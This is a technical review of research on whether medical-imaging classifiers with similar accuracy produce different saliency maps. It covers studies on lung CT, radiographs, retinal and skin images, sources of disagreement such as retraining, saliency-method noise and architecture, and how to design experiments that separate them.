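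A more serious problem is that the training and test sets may have shared patients. The dataset, IQ-OTH/NCCD, comes from Iraqi cancer hospitals, and *Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) describes it as 1,190 slices from 110 patients, or about 11 each. Poudel and Veksler do not mention keeping each patient's slices together when they divided the data. If they divided the slices at random, almost every test slice had neighbours from the same patient in the training set. A network could then do well by recognising the patient, perhaps from the outline of the chest or the brightness of the scan. Such clues can be anywhere in the image, so a leak between training and test sets could explain both the very high AUCs and the different maps.

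The networks also learned their filters from different images. The ResNet-50 learned its filters from everyday photographs, while the other two networks learned theirs from 2,176 CT images, including rotated, flipped and enlarged copies. Isolating the effect of architecture would require pretraining all three networks on the same images or pretraining none of them.

LIME's random sampling may also explain part of the disagreement. If two LIME runs on the same network had a correlation of only 0.25, noise alone could explain the disagreement. If the correlation between runs were 0.8, correcting for noise would raise the highest correlation between networks only from 0.25 to 0.32. Repeating LIME on the existing networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise, without new training.

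Poudel and Veksler also found that, in every misclassified image, the highlighted superpixels were mostly outside the lungs. They treat this as a sign of unreliable reasoning, but they don't report how many correct predictions showed the same pattern. The three networks also made only 14 errors in total, some of which may involve the same image.

Panboonyuen trained five networks on the same dataset, this time to distinguish normal, benign and malignant slices. Accuracy was 0.83 for EfficientNet-B0, 0.85 for ResNet-50, 0.87 for ResNet-101, 0.88 for DenseNet-161 and 0.89 for a vision transformer. On about 238 test images, the best network classified about 14 more correctly than the worst, so comparing the maps of all five doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of accuracy. The DenseNet-161 and the transformer differed by only about two images. In ten example slices, Grad-CAM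 often highlighted the edge of the image for the DenseNet-161, but highlighted the lesion in malignant cases for the transformer.

This resembles the example of a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 that highlight different parts of a radiograph, but the evidence for it is weak. Ten slices are too few to establish how often the maps differ. Panboonyuen defines measures of localisation, faithfulness and agreement between training runs but reports no values for them. The written findings also conflict. Panboonyuen writes in the abstract that Grad-CAM's fidelity "significantly degrades" for the transformer, but in the results section describes the transformer as having "highly precise localization". Both could be true, since a map can mark a lesion even if the output depends on something else, but showing this would require the missing faithfulness values. Panboonyuen does not mention keeping patients'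 slices together either.

### What a change of architecture adds to retraining

Arun and colleagues trained Inception-V3 twice and DenseNet-121 once for each of two diseases, starting each network from ImageNet weights. They had 10,675 radiographs for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and tested on 1,068 of them. For pneumonia, they had 14,863 and tested on 1,486.

The networks' scores were close. On pneumothorax, the two Inception networks had AUCs of 0.889 and 0.907, and the DenseNet had 0.909. On pneumonia, the Inception networks had 0.936 and 0.940, and the DenseNet had 0.927. A second training run of Inception changed the pneumothorax AUC by 0.018, almost as much as the largest gap between architectures (0.020). An AUC of about 0.9 on this test set has a standard error of roughly 0.014, so both differences could be due to chance.

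Arun and colleagues compared eight saliency methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, and used SSIM to measure how well the maps agreed. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. XRAI starts from Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions instead of single pixels. The table gives the average SSIM for XRAI, which had the highest agreement, and for SmoothGrad, which had the lowest agreement on pneumonia.

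| Method and disease | Same image, two Inception networks | Same image, Inception and DenseNet | Different images, one Inception network |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.646 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.184 | 0.315 |

Retraining the same architecture was enough to produce most of the disagreement. For XRAI on pneumonia, retraining Inception lowered the SSIM from 1 (identical maps) to 0.836, and switching to DenseNet lowered it to 0.754. Retraining alone thus produced two thirds of the drop seen with DenseNet. The share was about 70% for XRAI on pneumothorax and 90% for SmoothGrad on pneumonia. These shares are rough because SSIM is not a linear scale of disagreement, but they suggest that a comparison without a retraining baseline can greatly overstate the effect of architecture.

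Architecture still had some effect. On pneumonia, all eight methods produced more similar maps for two separately trained Inception networks than for an Inception and a DenseNet. On pneumothorax, only five methods did. Maps from SmoothGrad and its Integrated Gradients version were more similar between architectures than between training runs. Each comparison used only one pair of networks, so one unusual training run could reverse the order.

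The low scores are harder to interpret given the thresholds in the table's last column, which Arun and colleagues used in their experiment with random weights. On pneumothorax, the two architectures' XRAI maps of the same radiograph were less alike than one network's maps of different radiographs (0.487 against 0.631). The same was true of SmoothGrad on pneumonia and of plain gradients on pneumothorax (0.169 against 0.239). One possible reason is that SSIM depends on the general appearance of a network's maps, such as their grain and brightness, as well as on the regions they highlight. Comparing different patients' maps from different networks would remove this shared appearance, but Arun and colleagues do not report that comparison.

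The upper reference values come from networks trained to locate disease. The outputs of two U-Nets trained on expert outlines of pneumothoraces had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.976, and those of two RetinaNets trained to draw boxes around pneumonia had an SSIM of 0.802. XRAI's agreement between two Inception networks on pneumonia was the only saliency result higher than the matching reference value.

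The U-Nets' close agreement is unsurprising, because the expert outlines gave both of them the same target, whereas a classifier's training does not reward it for using any particular region. A pneumothorax also tends to cover a small part of a radiograph, so most of the area is empty in both outputs, which raises the SSIM. A U-Net also classified the radiographs about as well as the classifiers did, with an AUC of 0.893, and this may be the more useful result. Arun and colleagues recommend such networks when a hospital wants to locate the disease.

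Which method seems most stable across architectures depends on the measure. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), an earlier short paper on pneumonia, used Spearman correlation and found that Grad-CAM maps were the most similar across Inception and DenseNet, calling the method "highly agnostic to model architecture". By SSIM, XRAI scored higher. In the later study, Grad-CAM's maps have 10×10 cells for both networks, so a difference in resolution can't explain why the two networks' maps disagree. Smoothing 100 cells over a whole radiograph may make maps look alike, but Arun and colleagues point out that changing a single cell also alters a large patch of the enlarged map.

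In retinal photographs, Sigut and colleagues also found less agreement between architectures than between training runs of the same architecture. They trained VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and its relative Xception five times each. For every pair of architectures trained on the same photographs, the average correlation of the sector scores was around 0.125. Every pair except ResNet-50 and Xception had some negative correlations. Between training runs of one architecture, the median correlations for VGG-19 and Inception-V3 were generally between 0 and 0.25. ResNet-50 and Xception had higher medians, and some of their correlations exceeded 0.5.

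The comparison probably understates the effect of architecture, because the training runs also used different photographs. However, the architectures also differed in input size. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 received images 224 pixels wide, and the other two received images 299 pixels wide.

A simple model shows how weak a correlation of 0.125 is. Suppose that each map highlights exactly one of the seven regions, that all regions are equally common, and that two networks choose the same region in a fraction m of the photographs. The correlation over all regions and photographs is then

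r = (7m − 1)/6

If the networks highlight regions independently, they would highlight the same part of the eye in 1/7 of photographs, so m is 14% and r is 0. If r is 0.125, m is 25%, so the networks would highlight different parts in three out of four photographs. This is only an illustration, because real maps can highlight several regions at once.

The average agreement between architectures, 0.125, is well within the range of about −0.25 to 0.25 that Sigut and colleagues found between trained and untrained networks. To tell whether two trained networks agree less than a trained and an untrained one, we would need the average correlation with untrained networks, including its sign, because 0.25 is only the maximum.

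It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from differences in accuracy. Average accuracy was 94.7% for VGG-19, 94.1% for ResNet-50, 92.2% for Inception-V3 and 90.1% for Xception. The five ResNet-50 networks ranged from 134 to 144 correct answers on the 148 test photographs. On one of the five training subsets, however, the four architectures classified 135, 136, 136 and 137 photographs correctly. These four networks would allow a comparison at nearly equal accuracy, but Sigut and colleagues do not report the map correlations for them separately.

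On another subset, VGG-19 and Inception-V3 each classified 139 of the 148 photographs correctly. VGG-19 missed seven of the 73 eyes with glaucoma and wrongly flagged two of the 75 healthy eyes, while Inception-V3 missed two and wrongly flagged seven, so the networks labelled at least ten photographs differently. Changing one network's threshold might remove some of these differences. Sigut and colleagues do not report AUCs, which would help show whether the networks rank the eyes equally well.

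Maps can also differ noticeably when the architecture stays the same. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to tell melanomas from ordinary moles. The networks shared the same Inception-based architecture but differed in the sample of photographs they were trained on and in training settings such as the learning rate. Their average AUC was 0.85 on a test set of 200 melanomas and 200 moles.

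Young and colleagues then compared the maps of three networks that each had an AUC of 0.85. They report an average variation in SSIM of 20% for both Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that uses a sample of feature subsets. This presumably means an average SSIM of about 0.8. They also replaced one network's weights with random numbers in steps, and the first step lowered the SSIM by 23% for Grad-CAM and 17% for Kernel SHAP. Switching to another network with the same AUC therefore changed the maps about as much as randomising the first set of weights.

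Unlike Poudel and Veksler, Young and colleagues measured the noise of their saliency methods. Two Grad-CAM runs on the same network and image gave identical maps, while the maps from two Kernel SHAP runs had an average SSIM of 0.92. Sampling noise may therefore explain part of the variation in the Kernel SHAP maps, but not in the Grad-CAM maps.

Young and colleagues give the example of a melanoma that two networks, each with an AUC of 0.85, classified differently. One network correctly predicted melanoma with a confidence of 0.999. The other predicted a mole with a confidence of 0.996, and its maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. Young and colleagues conclude that networks with the same AUC can use "completely different rationales". The example supports a narrower conclusion, because these networks disagreed about the diagnosis as well as the region. The 30 networks also shared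 many errors. At least 25 of them misclassified the same 17 test images, which would be extremely unlikely if their mistakes were independent.

### Redundant evidence and noise

Arun and colleagues count low agreement between two networks' saliency maps against the method that produced them. They acknowledge that nothing forces two networks to have the same explanation, but they consider some stability across networks an ideal trait of a saliency method.

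Sigut and colleagues disagree because an image may contain redundant evidence, meaning several regions that each distinguish diseased from healthy patients equally well. Two training runs can then produce networks that perform equally well but rely on different regions. A faithful saliency method should produce different maps for these networks, and a method that always produced the same map would hide a real difference. Sigut and colleagues make this argument about training runs of one architecture, but it applies equally to two architectures.

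In glaucoma, a network that relies on the optic disc and one that relies on the layer of nerve fibres running towards it could both be right about the same eye. The disease thins the rim of the disc in several places. Sigut and colleagues also cite experiments in which other researchers covered more and more of the retina around the disc until the disc was no longer visible. Those researchers concluded that there may be significant information outside the disc, for example in the nerve fibre layer.

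However, Sigut and colleagues do not show that their own networks disagreed because of redundant evidence. Unstable saliency methods would also produce low correlations. Covering a region that only one network's map highlights would help distinguish the two explanations. If the map is faithful, that network's output should change more than the other's. Occlusion, one of the methods in the study, does something similar with small patches, but Sigut and colleagues pooled its results with those of six other methods when comparing architectures.

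Redundant evidence could also explain why two networks highlighted different regions of skin photographs. In *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Based Approach* (2021), Jaworek-Korjakowska, Brodzicki and colleagues trained networks to recognise whether a lesion was on the face, the trunk or limbs, or the palms and soles. Over five training runs each, ResNet-50 averaged 89.8% accuracy and DenseNet-121 averaged 90.2%. In the paper's examples, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the skin around the lesion for ResNet-50 and the lesion itself for DenseNet-121.

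The surrounding skin is legitimate evidence for this task because palms and soles have a distinctive pattern of ridges. Lesions also look different on different parts of the body. Both networks may therefore have relied on valid signs, although a highlighted background would be suspicious in a network that diagnoses melanoma.

DenseNet-121 was more confident than ResNet-50 on the example images, though. Its highest probabilities were close to 1, while ResNet-50's were between 0.4 and 0.7, so the lesion may have been the stronger evidence. Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues show only two images for each part of the body and do not measure how closely the networks' maps agree. The accuracies may also be less impressive than they seem, because lesions on the trunk and limbs make up 86% of the original images. If the test set had the same proportions, a program that always chose this class would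 be 86% accurate.

### Near-identical and merely similar scores

In the table below, scores count as near-identical if all reported accuracies differ by at most one percentage point and all reported AUCs by at most 0.01. Only Arun and colleagues' comparison of pneumonia networks includes both different architectures and a retraining baseline.

| Scores | Study and networks | Accuracy or AUC | Agreement between the networks' maps | Retraining baseline |
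|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical | Poudel and Veksler, lung CT: CNN and ResNet-50 | Accuracy 97.9% and 98.6%; AUC 0.99 for both | LIME correlation 0.25 | None |
| Near-identical | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia: Inception-V3 and DenseNet-121 | AUC 0.936 and 0.927 | SSIM 0.184 (SmoothGrad) to 0.754 (XRAI) | SSIM 0.270 (SmoothGrad) to 0.836 (XRAI) |
| Near-identical | Young and colleagues, melanoma: three networks with one architecture | AUC 0.85 for all | Average SSIM variation of 20% | The comparison itself, with different training data and settings |
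| Near-identical | Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues, body site of skin lesions: ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 | Accuracy 89.8% and 90.2% | Example images only | None |
| Similar | Poudel and Veksler, lung CT: vision transformer and each of the other networks | Accuracy 93.8% against 97.9% and 98.6%; AUC 0.99 for all | LIME correlation 0.22 and 0.24 | None |
| Similar | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax: Inception-V3 and DenseNet-121 | AUC 0.889 and 0.909 | SSIM 0.169 (gradients) to 0.487 (XRAI) | SSIM 0.176 (SmoothGrad) to 0.643 (XRAI) |
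| Similar | Sigut and colleagues, glaucoma: four architectures, 20 networks | Accuracy 87.2% to 97.3% | Average sector correlation about 0.125 | Medians mostly 0 to 0.25 for VGG-19 and Inception-V3, higher for ResNet-50 and Xception; training data also differed |
| Similar | Panboonyuen, lung CT: five architectures | Accuracy 83% to 89% | Ten example images only | Defined but not reported |

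## Experiments that change only the training run or only the saliency method

A ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 differ in architecture and come from separate training runs, and a saliency method may work differently on each. Any of these factors could make their maps differ, so researchers have run experiments that change only the training run or only the saliency method.

### Retraining the same architecture

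Watson and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 several times on MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest radiographs. They used 77,483 images labelled for oedema (fluid in the lungs), 47% of them positive. Every network started from pretrained weights and learned from the same images. Only the random seed or the order of the images changed between runs.

Networks trained with different seeds had an average accuracy of 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Their SHAP maps had a consistency of 0.33, which means the classifier behind the measure matched about 83% of the maps to the right network, compared with 50% for guessing. Integrated Gradients maps had a consistency of 0.20 with different seeds (about 90% matched correctly) and 0.12 with different image orders (about 94%). In three example radiographs, the SHAP maps of two networks differed over the lungs and heart as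 well as in the background.

Watson and colleagues contrast the 33% with 94% for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, in their abstract. The two figures come from different tasks. The 94% is for a support vector machine (SVM) that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and Watson and colleagues did not train an SVM on radiographs. Neural networks had consistencies between 0 and 0.22 on the digits, so the gap on that task is wider than the one in the abstract.

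The SVM is more useful as a check on the measurement than as an alternative to a CNN. For given data and settings, an SVM has a single best solution, so a new seed should barely change the trained model. The SVM's high score shows that the classifier could not tell apart the maps of two nearly identical models, so on digits it was not simply memorising which map came from which model. Memorising is easier with radiographs because they have far more pixels, so the check would be worth repeating on them.

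Combining networks did not raise the score for radiographs. Watson and colleagues built ensembles of three DenseNet-121s, each trained on part of the data, that voted on the diagnosis. Average accuracy rose from 75.7% to 80.8%, but the consistency of the SHAP maps was 0.337, almost the same as for single networks. (The same table also lists 0.367 for what seems to be the same comparison.)

This result does not rule out that ensembles make maps overlap more. Suppose that the maps of any two networks correlate at 0.4 and that the rest of each map is independent. The average map of three networks would then correlate with the average map of three others at

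3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.67

A classifier may still be able to tell the two averages apart, because it needs only a small difference that recurs in every patient. Correlation or top-k overlap would show whether the ensembles' maps had become more alike.

Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the networks rather than to the saliency methods. One of their arguments is that consistency was only weakly correlated with two standard measures of explanation quality (0.4 and −0.3). But the correlation would also be weak if the maps were equally unfaithful for all the networks. Their comparison of the networks' internal layers is better evidence. In CNNs trained on digits with different seeds, the final layers responded to the test images in very similar ways across networks, while a middle convolutional layer responded very differently. The networks had therefore reached similar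 outputs from different intermediate features, and a faithful map could reflect that difference.

### Starting weights, data order and dropout

A new random seed can change a network's starting weights, the order of its training examples and the effects of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any one of them. For every dataset and batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each update), Apicella and colleagues varied only the starting weights in one pool of 100 networks, only the data order in another, only the dropout pattern in a third, and all three in a fourth.

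They then compared the top-k overlap of maps from four saliency methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. All four gave similar results. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally had the lowest overlap, and changing everything at once lowered it about as much. Overlap was higher for networks that differed only in data order or dropout. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the two image datasets, the differences between the pools were much smaller.

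Apicella and colleagues suggest that saliency maps may overlap more for images than for tables by chance, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 map contains about 307 values, compared with a handful for a table. This is doubtful, because the overlap expected by chance is 10% in both cases. They also suggest that convolutional networks learn similar basic features in every run, but they could not test this because they used a different type of network for the tables.

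Another of their findings matters more for choosing between equally accurate networks. On the image datasets, overlap hardly changed when they varied how close to the best accuracy a network had to be, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Maps from networks with almost identical accuracy were therefore hardly more alike than maps from networks with slightly different accuracy. However, a stricter limit had little variation to remove, because the standard deviation of accuracy within a pool was at most 0.5 points.

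Starting weights may matter less in medical imaging, where developers often fine-tune a pretrained network. Each training run then begins with the same filters, and only the new final layers start from random values. This might partly explain why Watson and colleagues' DenseNets had a consistency of 0.33, while none of their single neural networks trained on digits exceeded 0.07. The images and architectures also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

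### Agreement within and across architectures

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared maps within and across architectures. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures, rather than medical images, that 25 people had rated for authenticity. To predict the average rating, they took six pretrained networks, froze all the convolutional layers and trained a small set of new final layers. They did this ten times for each network, with different seeds and data splits.

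The table shows the average agreement between the ten versions of each network. Barlow Twins is a ResNet-50 that learned its features without labels.

| Network | Grad-CAM, correlation | Grad-CAM, IoU of the top 5% | LIME, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
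| DenseNet-161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

Agreement across architectures was much lower, with Grad-CAM correlations moderate at best and LIME correlations low. Re Depaolini and Hasson also used a form of occlusion that covers squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels. Its maps were almost uncorrelated across architectures, except for a correlation of 0.35 between VGG-16 and VGG-19.

For Grad-CAM, they first averaged the ten maps from each architecture. This removes much of the variation between training runs, so that variation is unlikely to explain the low agreement. Their occlusion results are harder to interpret because the method takes so long that they ran it on only one version of each network. Without a retraining baseline, noise could account for part of the disagreement.

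The frozen layers make the contrast look larger than it would be after full retraining. All ten versions of a network started with the same feature maps, and the researchers then removed some maps from each version to improve its predictions. Apart from those removals, only the weights that Grad-CAM gives the maps could differ. Full retraining would change the maps too. Arun and colleagues, who trained their radiograph networks separately, found a much smaller contrast.

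The two VGG networks provide evidence that networks with different maps can also have learned different things. People tended to rate sharper, better-made pictures as more authentic, so a network could predict authenticity by judging picture quality. Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the predictions and ratings that quality could explain. The remaining correlation between them was 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four architectures, but only 0.01 for VGG-16 and 0.03 for VGG-19. The VGG networks had apparently learned to judge quality and little else. This was not evident from the overall scores, where VGG-19's predictions correlated better with the authenticity ratings (0.56) than ResNet-152's did (0.51).

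The Grad-CAM maps of the VGG networks also differed from those of the other architectures, perhaps partly because VGG's last feature maps have a higher resolution. But the two VGG networks' maps were also more alike than those of other pairs with occlusion and LIME, which do not use feature maps.

The low LIME correlations for Poudel and Veksler's lung CT networks could partly reflect random sampling. With a similar number of altered images per map (1,200), Re Depaolini and Hasson obtained LIME correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 even between separately trained versions, as the table shows. If LIME was about as reliable on the CT slices, sampling noise explains little of Poudel and Veksler's result. This assumes that Re Depaolini and Hasson drew new random alterations for each version, since reusing the same ones would have made the maps more alike.

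### When Grad-CAM highlights the wrong organ

Changing the saliency method while keeping the network fixed can move the highlighted region to another organ. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *HiResCAM*, traced one cause to the step in which Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map. Their own method, HiResCAM, omits this step and multiplies each value in the feature map by its own gradient:

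H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

Suppose a network has one feature map with two positions. The map's value is 1 over the lung and 3 over the heart, and the gradients there are 4 and −1. If the class score is a weighted sum of these values, the lung adds 4 to it and the heart subtracts 3. HiResCAM gives 4 for the lung and −3 for the heart. Grad-CAM multiplies both values by the average gradient, 1.5, which gives 1.5 for the lung and 4.5 for the heart, so it highlights the heart even though the heart lowered the score.

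Draelos and Carin found similar cases in a network trained on 36,316 chest CT scans. For ground-glass opacity, a hazy area in the lung, and for two other lung findings, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the chest wall. HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scan, highlighted the lung. Draelos and Carin suspect that some feature maps respond to light grey tissue. The three lung findings look light grey on CT, but the heart is lighter still. For three other findings, both methods highlighted plausible regions.

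HiResCAM sometimes produces a less reassuring map than Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a train, Grad-CAM highlighted the train for a VGG-16 classifier, while HiResCAM highlighted the tracks. A radiologist who trusted a similar Grad-CAM map might miss that a network relied on something that tends to appear with the object.

If a network's last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer, the HiResCAM values add up to the class score, apart from a constant. This guarantee applies to positions in the last feature maps, each of which depends on a large area of the original scan, so the map enlarged to the scan's size is only a rough guide to which pixels mattered.

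On average, the two methods differed less than these examples suggest. Draelos and Carin measured the share of each map that fell inside the organ where the abnormality can occur. For a network trained in the ordinary way, this share was 20.1% with Grad-CAM and 20.7% with HiResCAM. The difference was larger, 21.4% against 27.6%, for a network they had trained to keep its HiResCAM maps inside the correct organs. That training favours HiResCAM in the comparison, and the ground-glass example comes from the same network.

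Grad-CAM's gradient averaging is also harmless in some standard architectures. ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps over all positions before calculating the class score, so the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, and both methods produce the same saliency map apart from its scale. The same is true of DenseNet-121 if the saliency map uses the layer just before the network averages its feature maps. If Grad-CAM highlights a lung for one of these networks and a shoulder for the other, gradient averaging is not the cause. Gradient averaging can affect the maps for VGG, which has fully connected layers after its last feature maps.

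### Rankings that depend on the saliency method

Elangovan and Ting trained a DenseNet201, an InceptionV3 and a ResNet50V2 to sort chest radiographs into five classes. They trained only the final layer for the first ten epochs (passes through the training images), then fine-tuned nearly the whole network for ten more. All three networks finished with an AUC of at least 0.995. They compared each network's saliency maps at epoch 8 with its maps at epoch 19, so the experiment measures how much fine-tuning changed each network's maps, not whether different networks' maps agreed.

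They applied two saliency methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to the same layers. Grad-CAM++ is a version of Grad-CAM that weights some gradients more than others.

| Network | LayerCAM, IoU | Grad-CAM++, IoU | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

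Measured by IoU, InceptionV3's maps were the most stable under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201's were the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of network and saliency method, not on the network alone. ResNet50V2 ranked last under both methods by IoU but first under both by correlation, so the choice of measure affected its rank more than the choice of saliency method did.

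The other two networks switched order in average IoU when the saliency method changed, but pneumonia was the only class in which they did so. Under both methods, DenseNet201 had the higher IoU for normal lungs and COVID-19, and InceptionV3 had the higher IoU for tuberculosis and lung opacity. InceptionV3 had the higher average under LayerCAM mainly because tuberculosis, where its advantage was largest, received more than half the weight. DenseNet201 had the higher average under Grad-CAM++ because InceptionV3's IoU fell from 0.720 to 0.404 for COVID-19 and from 0.806 to 0.622 for normal lungs.

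With every radiograph weighted equally, the two networks were almost tied under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 led by 0.127 under Grad-CAM++. This result still supports Elangovan and Ting's main point, because someone who used only LayerCAM would have missed the difference. They trained each architecture only once, though, so another run of InceptionV3 might not show the same drop for COVID-19.

The paper recommends DenseNet201 for its "cross-method robustness", since its IoU was about 0.70 with either method. These scores mean that each method's maps changed by a similar amount during fine-tuning, not that LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ highlighted the same regions. If LayerCAM highlighted the left lung at both epochs and Grad-CAM++ highlighted the right lung at both, the two scores would still be equal. DenseNet201 may also have had less to learn. In the paper's appendix, its AUC is 0.995 at both epochs,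 while InceptionV3's rises from 0.969 to 0.998.

### Nine networks and nine saliency methods

Thanusanth, Thuseethan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-aware Robustness Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, applied nine saliency methods to each of nine networks trained on breast ultrasound images. They measured the IoU between each map and the expert-outlined lesion, so their scores reflect localisation rather than agreement between maps. Because they tested every combination, their results can still be used to compare the effect of the network with the effect of the method.

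Five of the networks had the same accuracy, 91.14%: a DenseNet, two small CNNs (MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNet) and two transformers. Averaged over all methods, their IoU ranged from 0.097 for the vision transformer to 0.141 for MobileNetV2. Averaged over the five networks, IoU ranged from 0.049, for a method based on sensitivity to small changes in the input, to 0.178, for SHAP. Average IoU therefore varied about three times as much across methods as across networks.

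In an analysis of variance of the 45 values, the saliency method accounts for 52% of the variation and the network for 12%. The remaining 36% comes from particular combinations of the two, together with chance. For example, the Swin transformer had a higher IoU than ShuffleNet with plain gradients (0.169 versus 0.071) but a lower one with Grad-CAM (0.055 versus 0.153), so which of the two networks an evaluation favoured would depend on the saliency method it used.

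These percentages come from one small dataset. The accuracies are consistent with each of the five networks classifying 72 of 79 test images correctly, and each network was apparently trained only once, so a good deal of the 36% may be due to chance. Two maps can also have the same IoU with a lesion but highlight different parts of the image, so the percentages do not measure how much the method or the network affects how well maps agree with each other.

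One pair of results also suggests that software settings matter. Class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, combines the last feature maps using the final layer's weights. For a standard ResNet-50, the two methods should highlight the same regions. But in Thanusanth and colleagues' results, the brightest point of the map fell inside the lesion for 13% of images with CAM and 29% with Grad-CAM. The gap could be explained by a different layer, target class or final layer in one of the calculations.

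### Maps from networks with random weights

Two networks' maps can also look alike because the saliency method mainly traces the edges in a scan, which it would do for any network. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this problem using networks with random weights and, in a similar test, networks trained on random labels.

According to Draelos and Carin's summary, three methods failed these tests because they still gave convincing maps. They were guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network; its combination with Grad-CAM; and a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. High agreement between a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 under guided backpropagation would therefore be little reason to think that the two networks use the same evidence.

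A map that passes the test depends on the network's weights, but it may still misrepresent how the output depends on the image. For example, Grad-CAM passes, yet it can highlight the heart when the lung raised the score.

A very noisy method can also pass the random-weights test. For SmoothGrad on pneumonia, retraining Inception was enough to lower the similarity of the maps below the threshold that Arun and colleagues used for that test. A score below the threshold with random weights would therefore not show that SmoothGrad can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

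### How to separate the causes

To find out how much of the disagreement comes from architecture, a researcher needs to train each architecture several times and apply several saliency methods to every network. The comparisons below then isolate the possible causes.

| What stays the same | What changes | Possible causes of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Network and saliency method | Only the method's random sampling | Sampling noise |
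| Architecture, data and saliency method | Training run | Sampling noise and training |
| Data and saliency method | Architecture and training run | Sampling noise, training and architecture |
| Network | Saliency method | Sampling noise and differences between methods |

The effect of architecture is the difference between the second and third rows. The researcher should calculate it separately for each saliency method, because the results may differ. Suppose that retraining gives a top-k overlap of 0.70 with Grad-CAM, and changing the architecture as well gives 0.50. With Integrated Gradients, the figures are 0.30 and 0.28. The effect of architecture is then 0.20 with Grad-CAM but only 0.02 with Integrated Gradients. The networks might differ mainly in the broad regions they rely on, or the Integrated Gradients maps might vary so much between runs that they hide the effect.

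Every comparison between networks should also use the same saliency method with the same settings. If one vendor supplies Grad-CAM maps and another supplies SHAP maps, a difference between the maps could come entirely from the methods.

A permutation test needs enough training runs to make a small p-value possible. With four runs of each of two architectures, there are 35 ways to divide the eight networks into two groups of four. If architecture makes no difference, each division is equally likely to produce the largest gap between agreement within groups and agreement across them, so the true division has a 1/35 chance of doing so, or about 3%. With three runs of each, there are only ten divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 10%. With five runs of each, there are 126 divisions, and the p-value can be as low as 0.8%.

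Pretraining complicates even this design. If all the ResNet-50s start from one set of pretrained weights and all the DenseNet-121s from another, networks with the same architecture also share a starting point. Their maps may agree more because of those shared weights, and researchers would mistake the extra agreement for an effect of architecture. Arun and colleagues' radiograph networks all started from ImageNet weights. They estimated that retraining accounted for most of the disagreement, but even that estimate may understate the role of chance in training. A researcher could avoid the problem by pretraining each architecture several times and fine-tuning one network from each pretrained copy.

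## Mathematical reasons why equal scores permit different saliency maps

An AUC depends only on a network's outputs for the test patients. A saliency map also depends on what the network would output for altered versions of a scan and, for methods such as Grad-CAM, on its internal layers. Equal AUCs put little constraint on those other outputs or the internal layers. Two networks' maps can therefore differ because the networks rely on different evidence, because their gradients differ in directions that the data do not cover, or because the saliency method responds to internal details that do not affect the output.

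### Two signs that always occur together

Suppose a disease leaves two signs in a scan, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the data, every patient has both signs or neither. Network P outputs x₁, and network Q outputs x₂. If the signs occur in 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a tie counts as half, both networks have an AUC of

0.8 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.85

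P and Q also give every patient the same output. But P's gradient is (1, 0) and Q's is (0, 1), so their saliency maps do not overlap.

Other networks fit the same data equally well. One network could output max(x₁, x₂), which is 1 if at least one sign is present, and another could output min(x₁, x₂), which is 1 only if both are. The last column of the table gives the drop in output from covering each sign in turn, assuming a covered sign counts as absent.

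| Output | Patient with only x₁ | Patient with only x₂ | Occlusion map for a patient with both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (network P) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| x₂ (network Q) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |

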